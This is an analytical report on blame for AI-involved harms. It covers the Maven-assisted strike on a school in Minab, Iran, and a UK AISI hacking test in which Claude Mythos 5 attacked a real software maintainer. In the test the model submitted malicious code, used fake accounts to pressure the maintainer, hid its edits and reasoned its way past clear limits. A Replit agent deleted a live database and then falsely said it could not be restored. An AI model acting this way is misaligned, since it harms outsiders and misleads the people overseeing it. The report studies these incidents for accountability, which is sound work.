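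Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi's investigation for Airwars, which records civilian casualties. Engineers had trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, and US special forces used them at Baledogle air base. Colin Carroll, who led the integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. That made it a convenient place to try out unproven software on people who, like pedestrians in Tempe, had not agreed to a trial, and errors there were probably less likely to come to light.

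Airwars found that civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The comparison has to rely on dates because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, and other things changed at about the same time. President Donald Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, and the military carried out 35 strikes there that year, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If 30 strikes killed six civilians in one year and 60 strikes killed nine in another, deaths would rise by half while deaths per strike would fall by a quarter. Airwars' finding is a good reason to doubt that AI made targeting safer, but it is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the additional harm.

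Shabibi links Maven more directly to one attack in Syria. During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. The attack killed two farm workers and tore off the right arm of a third, a man named Barakat. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish who was inside. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

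By 2024 Central Command was using Maven to find possible targets in the Middle East. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg (2024) that Maven did not verify these targets and that a person checked every step involving AI, adding that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off." A senior official had boasted of AI's role in strikes on Iraq that February, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. If the military does not record when it uses AI, even an honest inquiry may not be able to determine what part the software played.

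### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of a compound belonging to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show it inside the compound's wall in 2013 and behind its own wall by October 2016. It had three separate entrances. A football pitch was visible from above by August 2017, and by 2018 the school had painted its walls pink and blue. It also had a website and social media accounts.

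American databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility. On March 11 the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had traced the strike to outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post's sources said the building had been labeled a factory or an arms depot in the intelligence.

Years before the war, an analyst studying possible targets noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Bloomberg report summarised for Russian state media by Shafirko (2026) in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*. But the tool was not connected to the official database from which the military chooses targets, so the note never reached commanders. CNN reported in July that intelligence systems had also displayed warnings that the target information was out of date, and that users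 ignored them.

In the last days of February, Trump asked for an overwhelming air assault, which left planners less time to compile targets, officials told Bloomberg. The United States then hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help, ten times what had been possible before the system existed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* By April 9 the total was over 13,000, according to Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity.

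Even at that scale, checking every target may have been possible. If comparing each target with recent images and local websites took an hour, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one working week. Analysts also have more time to check a fixed building than a moving car, and the military had considered this building a possible target for years.

Airstrikes on Iran began at about 9:45 a.m. on a Saturday, which is a school day there. At around 11:00 the head of the boys' section decided to close, and staff began telephoning parents. Missiles started hitting the area at about 11:22, before many parents had arrived. The school was the fourth building hit in a series of nine strikes that lasted a minute and a half.

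Counts of the dead differ:

- The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted at least 156, according to Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), or 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). About 120 were children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).
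- Iran's figure in March was at least 168, as cited by Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Its later list had 156 names or entries, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers.
- Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gives at least 165.
- Defense One (2026) and Crootof, writing in the spring, both used 175.

The higher figures mostly date from the first months, when workers were still identifying remains.

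### What Maven did

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its most important targets and help choose the weapons. That account describes the whole campaign, but EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site of the school. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Pentagon officials likewise say Maven does not select targets independently.

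These statements are compatible, since Maven could have recommended the building because the database listed it as military, and an officer could then have approved it. Early speculation focused on Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, which was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon. Defense One objected that Claude was only one component of Maven. No published evidence shows that Claude, or any other model in the system, invented or altered the information about the school.

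Most of the explanation for the strike comes from people who would not give their names:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| American forces hit the school | The UN mission and several independent investigations. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack |
| The military hit about 1,000 targets on the first day | Central Command |
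| The target database was out of date | Unnamed officials, through the New York Times and Bloomberg |
| An analyst had recorded the change in an unconnected tool | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Users ignored warnings about old data | CNN's report |
| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg's report |
| Trump's request shortened the planning | Unnamed officials, through Bloomberg |

The anonymous accounts are consistent with each other, and satellite images confirm that the building had stopped looking like part of a base long before the strike. But the officials may have reasons to stress some failures over others. Someone who maintained the database, for example, might prefer to talk about Maven.

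### From "done by Iran" to a war crime

On March 7 Trump said that the strike was "done by Iran", whose weapons he called inaccurate. He also suggested that Iran had Tomahawks, the cruise missiles that hit the school, although the United States was the only side known to have them. Four days later the New York Times published the finding about outdated coordinates. Trump afterwards said that "mistakes are made", without identifying who made them, and that "nobody did that on purpose". He promised to accept the inquiry's findings.

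Others had already proposed harsher labels. Human Rights Watch (2026) called in March for a war-crimes investigation that would examine whether the attackers should have known about the school. Amnesty International (2026) raised the possibility that the attack was reckless, and The American Prospect titled its article *Negligence in Action* (2026).

In mid-September the UN mission reported that it had found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians. On September 18 Bloomberg reported that American officials described the strike as a "cascade of preventable failures". Bloomberg listed gaps in the information about the site, cuts to civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI.

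| Label | Individuals | Commanders | Contractors | Victims' families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran did it | No American has to answer | Same | Nothing to explain | Must look to Iran |
| Outdated data | Database staff may face discipline | Must explain why nobody verified the target | Can say the software used the data it received | A voluntary payment at most |
| "Mistakes are made" | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Nothing to explain | Perhaps condolences |
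| Overreliance on AI | Officers who accepted the recommendation risk becoming crumple zones | Must defend the pace and the checks | May have to change the product; immune from most lawsuits | No practical claim against the maker |
| "Cascade of preventable failures" | Blame spread over many small decisions | Leaders who cut staff or set deadlines come into view | One contributor among several | Stronger moral case, but no automatic payment |
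| Reckless war crime | Prosecution, if they knew of the risk | Prosecution for their own orders or for failing to control subordinates | Possible liability for anyone who knowingly helped | The state owes full compensation |

Several of these labels can be true at once. For example, a cascade may include both an outdated database and a person who acted recklessly.

### Who knew about the risk?

The mission concluded that the school was the "intended point of impact", which rules out a missile that missed its target. This does not mean that anyone intended to kill children, because a crew that believed the school was a barracks would also aim at it. The mission's more serious finding was that the United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and recklessly went ahead.

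The ignored warnings reported by CNN could support that finding, depending on who saw them. If the officer who approved the strike read a notice that the entry was years old and did nothing, "reckless" is a reasonable description. If the notice appeared on an analyst's screen and the officer never heard about it, the officer may have been only negligent, or may have correctly followed a bad procedure. The frequency of such warnings also matters, because users who see the same notice on half of all targets soon stop reading it. If warnings were that common, whoever runs the system has to explain why it contained so many old entries.

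Forensic Architecture, a research group at the University of London, argued that American forces had a second opportunity after the first news reports about the school, when they could have reassessed the site before carrying out further strikes.

The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information, so the mission had to infer what American personnel knew. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, describes the finding as a reckless failure to verify the target and thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. A writer in Opinio Juris objects more strongly, finding the mission's analysis unconvincing despite having no doubt that the United States committed war crimes in Iran.

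Lawyers also disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The United States does not belong to the International Criminal Court. The court could try Americans for Minab only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, and the United States can veto a referral.

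### Repairs before findings

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a thorough investigation on March 13. Officials told Reuters that it is the kind of Army inquiry that can lead to discipline. In late June, Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) said that the public was no closer to answers. In November, the Pentagon said that the investigation was still continuing, and it had not formally accepted responsibility. No punishment has become public.

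Congress has mostly asked questions. In March, 46 senators and more than 120 House members wrote to demand answers, and the House members asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target. In July, 25 senators pressed the Pentagon to release its report. No Republican signed the Senate's March letter, but on November 9 a Republican congressman, Thomas Massie, introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth. Massie told reporters "There's no fog of war on the first day," and the fourth article cites Minab and alleges that Hegseth's changes to civilian protection contributed to the deaths.

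Those changes reversed a programme from the previous administration. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and then hired about 166 people to carry it out, according to Crootof. Under Hegseth, it scrapped the policies and eliminated the positions. An inspector general later found that the military no longer had the staff or tools to comply with two laws on civilian casualties.

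It is hard to say whether the lost staff would have saved the school. The database entry had been wrong since 2016 at the latest, including while the programme was running, so the cuts did not create the error. But the staff might have caught it in a final review before the war, because their job was to ask who lived or worked around a target.

Central Command changed its procedures without waiting for the inquiry. It made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information, such as websites, and has stricter rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

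It makes some sense to use more AI after a failure blamed partly on AI, because the evidence that the building was a school was public, and software can search public sources for thousands of buildings faster than people can. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, so an analyst who finds an error has to get somebody else to fix it. People can also ignore the new flags, as they reportedly ignored earlier warnings.

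The software could also mislead its users. Suppose ten of 1,000 listed targets are really civilian, and the software catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Analysts will receive about 59 flags, and about 50 of those will be false alarms. The software won't flag the tenth civilian building, and officers may trust that building's entry more than they did before because it has passed a check.

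### Does blaming AI hide the flawed process?

Crootof argued in April that blaming the technology would be a mistake if the inquiry confirmed that AI had played a role. In her view, the Pentagon had a "deeply flawed decision-making process" for choosing targets, whatever software it used. The Kunduz and Kabul strikes support her argument, since in both cases people decided what they were looking at and discounted evidence that they were wrong. She also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

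Most of what emerged later fits her account too. A paper target list would have contained the same wrong entry, and connecting the analyst's tool to the database did not require AI. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), one expert said that AI could have played a role but that failing to update the intelligence was ultimately a human error. Another expert warned that AI models sometimes change a digit or make something up. That can happen, but the reports about Minab describe an old record that nobody corrected.

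People who think AI changed the process itself point mainly to speed. DefenseScoop reported that Cooper said AI tools can do work in seconds that used to take hours or days. Suppose one target entry in 200 is out of date and the checks never improve. An opening day with 100 targets would include 0.5 wrong targets on average, and one with 1,000 would include five. At the same error rate, a commander who could once expect to get through the first day without striking a wrong target no longer could. The rate will probably rise too if the same number of analysts checks ten times as many targets.

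Crootof accepts much of this. She writes that AI spreads the effects of bad data "at unprecedented speed and scale" and can make people overconfident. She disagrees with AI's critics largely about what to fix. She wants to restore the civilian-protection staff, which would help with any target list. But if planners could always add targets faster than the staff could check them, the military would also need to limit how many targets it approves in a day, based on how many its people can verify. Maven made 1,000 targets a day possible, and Trump and his commanders chose to attack that many.

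"Overreliance on AI" is a fair criticism of that choice, but it is misleading if people take it to mean that the software malfunctioned, because a malfunction can be fixed with an update, and Central Command has already made one.

### Accidents without a remedy

Crootof also argues that the law leaves victims of wartime accidents without a remedy, which would apply to Minab if the strike was an accident. She adds that this gap lets people accused of recklessness answer, "It's war. Accidents happen." She predicted that the United States would eventually call Minab some kind of "tragic accident".

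The gap may be narrower than Crootof suggests. Joseph Orenstein, writing in Just Security, argues that calling the strike a simple accident does not settle whether it was legal. In a passage quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), he writes that approving a strike on a fixed site without current, verified intelligence itself violates the duty to take precautions. A state can break that duty without wanting to hurt anyone. If he is right, the United States owes reparations for Minab even if no individual committed a crime, and the gap covers only accidents that happen despite proper checks.

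In practice the families gain little from this, because they have nowhere to enforce it. American law excludes compensation claims arising from combat and, as in the Patriot case, protects military contractors from product liability. The UN mission urged the United States to pay full compensation but cannot order it to. Payment depends on the US government's goodwill, as it did for the families of Iran Air Flight 655. In March 2026 China pledged $200,000 through the Red Cross for the injured and bereaved, or about $1,280 for each person killed.

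## An AI agent's attack on a real software project during a government test, 2026

Another failure occurred five months after the strike on Minab, and investigators had much better records of it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked a software project unrelated to the test. AISI had a log of the model's actions and written reasoning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", applying to the company's own product a label that people normally apply to a person or a company.

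### The test and the maintainer

In this kind of test, AISI gives an AI agent (a model that works through a long task on its own) a simulated computer network and asks it to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

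In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm, though AISI admitted that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on "human vigilance".

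This was literally an experiment, and AISI had good reasons for running it. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking to find out what a capable attacker could do with these models. AISI said it exists to uncover such behaviour, "surfacing it in a controlled evaluation". But the controls protected AISI's own systems, not the maintainer, who had not agreed to take part and heard from AISI and the hosting platform only afterwards. In Tempe, Uber at least employed the person it relied on to prevent a crash, whereas AISI ended up relying on a stranger who did not know a test was under way.

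### What each body blamed

The first explanations differed. Anthropic drew attention to testing in general. It said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" AI agents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Dunton (2026) wrote in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the models "went rogue". AISI blamed the agent's persistence but also listed its own mistakes.

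On October 23 both bodies published studies of the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers and users intend. AISI (2026) summarised its findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and the full experiments are in a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Both October studies concentrate on the model. To find out what the two organisations thought they had done wrong themselves, a reader has to go back to AISI's August report and to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31. Taken together, the documents divide the blame as follows:

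| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Biased reasoning that treated real people as simulated; attacks that it called harmful when asked separately | Severe dishonesty; biased reasoning; recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task |
| The test setup | Open internet access, filters off, and an error in some runs that made the task look impossible within its limits | Open internet access and filters off |
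| The institute | Did not reconsider internet access soon enough as models improved; had no live monitoring; never told the agent to leave outsiders alone | Deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice at the time |
| The developer | May have trained the model in a way that favoured convenient conclusions, though AISI lacked the data to confirm this | Used some flawed training exercises that rewarded cheating; neglected to monitor tests run by outside partners |
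| What the body changed | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring, and checks that tasks are solvable | A pause in outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then new rules for testers; automatic blocking of escape attempts in its own tests and riskier training |

The two bodies mostly agree, and each accepts some blame. How serious their faults were depends partly on what they knew before July. AISI was relying on Anthropic's alignment training, and explained that it had not previously been clear that models with such training needed an explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. Yet Anthropic wrote that the documents it publishes with its models had already described both of this model's main failings, biased reasoning and recklessness, which were reasons for caution.

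A more recent warning came on July 21, when OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's test began four days later, which left little time to redesign the test but enough to pause it. AISI's best defence is that testers commonly allowed open internet access. That makes recklessness hard to argue, but it does not rule out negligence, since a whole field can be careless. AISI says it was already using finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

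Neither body was well placed to judge itself, because they worked closely together, sharing transcripts and findings, and both had a stake in the answer. They have brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to carry out an independent review. AISI's August report mentions no discipline for staff and no compensation for the maintainer, though it says AISI helped remove what the agent had left behind. The Record reported that the disclosures raised questions about liability, but nobody had suffered a loss that a court could easily measure.

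Anthropic had restarted outside hacking tests by the end of August, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that AISI could resume most of its own. Mythos 5 also stayed in use. AISI had reassured readers, correctly, that its test conditions did not reflect how the public gets access to such models, but the organisations Anthropic invites to use Mythos 5 for defensive security work also get it without the filters. In August Anthropic was still drawing up safety practices for them.

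### Dishonest, reckless or mistaken?

Whether "dishonesty" is the right word depends partly on whether the model took the maintainer for a real person or a character in the exercise. Bluffing in poker is not dishonest, because all the players have agreed to a game that includes it. If Mythos 5 had good grounds for treating the maintainer as a character, its fake accounts were closer to a bluff. In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

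Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by recreating the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, but without an internet connection. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test or that the internet was real. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack was outside the task and would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

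The researchers also asked the model whether the maintainer was real and collected its bad arguments. In 90 percent of its answers, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a fictional character, although many human programmers keep such files. In 34 percent, it argued circularly that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. It sometimes cited the clocks' date of 2026 as evidence, although that was the correct year. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the task.

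This is strong evidence against an innocent mistake, because correcting a mistaken belief should have stopped the attack. It is weaker evidence of dishonesty, because the researchers had to rely on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and they could verify neither. The maintainer in the recreated scenario was simulated, so a model that suspected this was right, even if its arguments were bad. The researchers think such suspicions did not undermine their main findings about Mythos 5.

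"Reckless" fits the evidence better. In one recreated run, the model wrote "it's public GitHub, careful — but this is presumably staged", referring to the site that hosted the project, and then attacked. A person who wrote that would have noticed a serious risk to somebody else and gone ahead on a convenient assumption. The fake identities still had a deceptive effect on the maintainer, whether or not the model thought the maintainer was a real person.

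### The objection to "went rogue"

Singhal's *The Conscience Fallacy* does not discuss the July incident, but its argument applies directly. Singhal holds that a model can "go rogue" only relative to limits that people set, and that the same behaviour may break one company's policy and comply with another's. Anyone who says that a model went rogue is therefore reporting "a gap in human judgment as an act of the machine". Singhal considers this a new form of blaming the computer, a habit Nissenbaum criticised in 1996. The worry is that a developer will respond to a failure by adding another safeguard to the model, while the people who made the decisions are left out of the record. In Singhal's view, only people and institutions can be held to account, each according to what they knew, what authority they had and whether they could have intervened.

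AISI's conduct supports part of this. It called the agent's actions "unsanctioned", but it had never told the agent not to target outsiders. Saying the agent "went rogue" also leaves out the open internet connection, the missing monitor and the task that looked impossible. Singhal wants incident reports to cover who made the decisions, but neither body's main accounts name the person who approved internet access or decided the model was ready for outside testers.

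The argument fits less well in two places. Singhal says that when a model crosses the line, it reveals a situation its makers did not foresee, but Anthropic had published warnings about this kind of behaviour. And although AISI had not written the line down, Mythos 5 could state it correctly when asked. An investigator needs to record, as a fact about the model, that the rule was available to it but did not control what it did.

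People who describe a model in moral terms can reply that this helps them predict its behavior. Calling a failure a "bug" suggests that a correction will fix it, while calling it "motivated reasoning" suggests that the model will explain the correction away, as Mythos 5 mostly did in AISI's experiment. The second term also suggests that a monitor that relies on the model's reasoning will miss harmful acts. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Someone who expects this will check the network traffic as well as the model's explanation.

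Describing a failure as a model's misconduct can also lead back to people's decisions. Anthropic suspected that its models had learned to cheat, so it trained one on 80 real exercises in which cheating could succeed. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems, and none of the company's ordinary models behaved as badly. Anthropic then explained that such exercises had got into training because staff had produced them faster than the company could check them, and because human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The investigation traced a fault in the model to decisions about staffing and speed, roughly as Singhal would want. However, Anthropic chose to publish this explanation, and a less forthcoming company could have said only that the model cheated.

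Calling a model dishonest does not excuse its developer either. A kennel that tells buyers a dog bites takes on a greater duty of care, because it can no longer plead ignorance. The same should apply to a company that publishes evidence that its model is reckless and then supplies the model with its filters off.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic has corrected the fault. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. eWeek's *Anthropic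 Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs. The scenarios and definitions differed, so the two figures can both be right. Anthropic did not give AISI the model to test before release, so there was no independent result when it came out.

### Two decisions about deployment

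In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying it out. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission. The agent then told him he could not restore the data, which turned out to be false. Lemkin accused it of lying. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said such a deletion should never have been possible.

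Masad treated the failure as a missing safeguard. Replit separated its development databases from those holding live data, and the agent stayed on the market. That fix works whether the agent was careless, confused or dishonest, much as a sealed network would have protected the maintainer from Mythos 5. But it does not address the false report, which could have led a customer to give up on data that still existed. Unlike the maintainer, Lemkin had chosen to use the agent.

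OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it. The decision came before anyone outside the company could be harmed. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

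A description of a model's conduct led OpenAI to give up a planned product, which is good evidence that such descriptions need not be excuses. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and Singhal objects to this arrangement throughout the industry. OpenAI had released the earlier GPT-6 Astra, although AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this model attempted such attacks more often than its predecessors. The different treatment may be justified. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with its filters off, and in 89 percent of runs the model's output described the results it was seeing as fabricated, so its behaviour in those tests may be a poor guide to ordinary use. Outsiders would need OpenAI's test results for both models to judge whether it applied the same standard to each.

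## Whether labels change whom people blame: experiments and incident records

Singhal fears that when people say a model "went rogue", they stop asking about the people behind it. Researchers have tested related claims by giving volunteers short fictional stories about failures and asking whom they blame. Many of these experiments are about cars, and the best known recreates the situation in Tempe, where the software and the person supervising it both failed.

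### When the driver and the car both fail

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked Americans recruited online to read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. In the main versions, one driver drove and a second was supposed to correct mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it.

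When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first study, a machine that wrongly took over and swerved into the pedestrian received a blame score of 84, and the person it had overruled received 19. When both drivers failed to avoid the pedestrian, participants blamed the machine less if the other driver was human. In a car resembling a Tesla on Autopilot, with a machine driving and a person supervising, the person scored 73 and the machine 57. In a car with two machine drivers, each scored about 68, which is about 11 points more than the machine paired with a person received for the same mistake.

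The published version, by Awad and Levine (2020), added two more studies. The last column below gives the extra blame participants put on the human when both drivers had failed:

| Study | Participants | Story | Extra blame on the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786, online | Plain text, an avoidable death | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382, online | The same | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389, online | A choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
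| 4 | 375, online | A realistic news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | The same article | 2.6 |

The effect is much smaller in the sample that best represents the American public. Studies 4 and 5 used the same articles, so the drop from 10.7 to 2.6 points probably comes from the different readers. Participants in the first two studies had a median age of about 33, and more than half had degrees. In the national sample, the median age was 49 and 30 percent had degrees. Its participants gave both drivers average scores between about 66 and 70. The result for Study 3 is also fragile, since the 2018 version reported no reliable difference, while the later analysis, which left out participants who had rated the car's programmer, found a small one.

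Awad and Levine predicted that juries would be too lenient with carmakers when the driver had also made a mistake, and suggested that federal safety standards might be needed instead. A gap of 2.6 points is weak support for that prediction, though there may be other good reasons for such standards. Juries can also blame the driver more and still punish the company. The *Benavides* jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on the driver but awarded punitive damages against Tesla.

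*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people excuse a driver who could hardly have prevented the crash. Each of the 250 participants read one of five stories in which a car drove itself without trouble for a long time, then suddenly signalled for the driver to take over. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. In one story the driver had been paying attention, while in the other four the driver had been using the car's screen or daydreaming, for a shorter or longer time.

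Participants understood that distraction made drivers less aware of the road and less able to take over. They still put most of the responsibility on the driver, rating the manufacturer about 56 points lower and the car about 65 points lower. They put about as much blame on a driver whose mind had wandered as on one who had chosen to look for a podcast. This is the best experimental support for Elish's moral crumple zone, because participants blamed the driver even though they saw that the driver had little control. But only 50 people read each story, so the researchers could have missed a modest shift of blame toward the manufacturer.

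Other researchers have found the opposite. A study led by Peng Liu found that people blamed a partly automated car's system and its manufacturer more than the driver, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver*. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that participants blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers who made mistakes in the same situations. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who’s to Blame?*, used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a person and a machine acted independently. In their first two studies, participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, whether that was the person or the machine.

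Some of these results are compatible. A person can think that a self-driving car deserves more blame than a human driver would for the same mistake, and that a supervisor who was supposed to catch the mistake deserves most of the blame. But Liu's study also concerned supervised cars, so it conflicts directly with the findings of Awad and Beckers, and a company that blames the operator can't count on the public to agree.

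### How mock jurors divided the fault

Participants in the car studies could give every party 100 points. American juries, however, often have to divide 100 percent of the fault among the parties, and they can't assign any to an AI system because it is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed around both constraints.

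They recruited 199 American adults with university degrees and taught them a simplified legal test. A party was at fault if it had acted without reasonable care, if the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and if such harm was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four stories. In every story the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who had used an AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it. The researchers wrote each story with a rough division of fault in mind:

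| Story | What happened | Intended fault: victim / company / user | Answers that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them AI, and posted recordings of her crying for help. A scammer played one to her husband, who paid without calling her. Nobody knows which tool made it. | 20 / 0 / 80 | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor. He followed its diet, which was safe, and his friend's advice to fast, which put him in hospital. | 50 / 0 / 50 | 9.5% |
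| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot. The company trained the chatbot on it, strangers extracted long passages, and the publisher cancelled the author's contract. | 10 / 45 / 45 | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI agent to fix his website. The agent deleted the records of a neighbour who shared the server and had ignored advice to make backups. | 50 / 25 / 25 | 37.1% |

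In the first round, participants could assign fault to the AI as well as to the three human or corporate parties. Among the 190 who passed an attention check on both stories, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault at least once. Participants blamed the AI far more often when the company had contributed to the harm. One participant assigned blame in the way Singhal fears, giving the agent in the data-loss story 65 percent of the fault and the company no separate share, reasoning that the company had not been directly involved in the deletion. Another gave the agent 35 percent but pointed out that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

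In the second round, the researchers explained that the AI could not bear fault and asked participants to divide the fault again among the victim, the company and the user. On average, participants came close to the intended division in the kidnapping and manuscript stories. They assigned 64 percent of the fault to the man with the kidney condition and 41 percent to the neighbour without backups, though the intended share for each was 50 percent.

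These judgements tended to match participants' answers about whether each party caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. When those answers implied that one careless party was more at fault than another, participants gave that party at least as large a share in 84 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent if the shares had been shuffled at random.

### Where the machine's share went

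Three participants began with the same division for the leaked manuscript and ended with different ones:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved the AI's whole share of the fault to the company. Participant B increased everyone else's share in proportion. Participant C moved more than the AI's share to the victim and the user, so the company ended up with less fault than before.

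Nguyen and colleagues call blame that moves from the AI to the victim or user "leakage", and they measure it against two baselines. The first assumes that the company should absorb all of its AI's fault, and by that measure leakage occurs in B, in C and in 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI. The second assumes that everyone's share should grow in proportion, and by that measure it occurs in C but not B, and in 27 percent of the answers.

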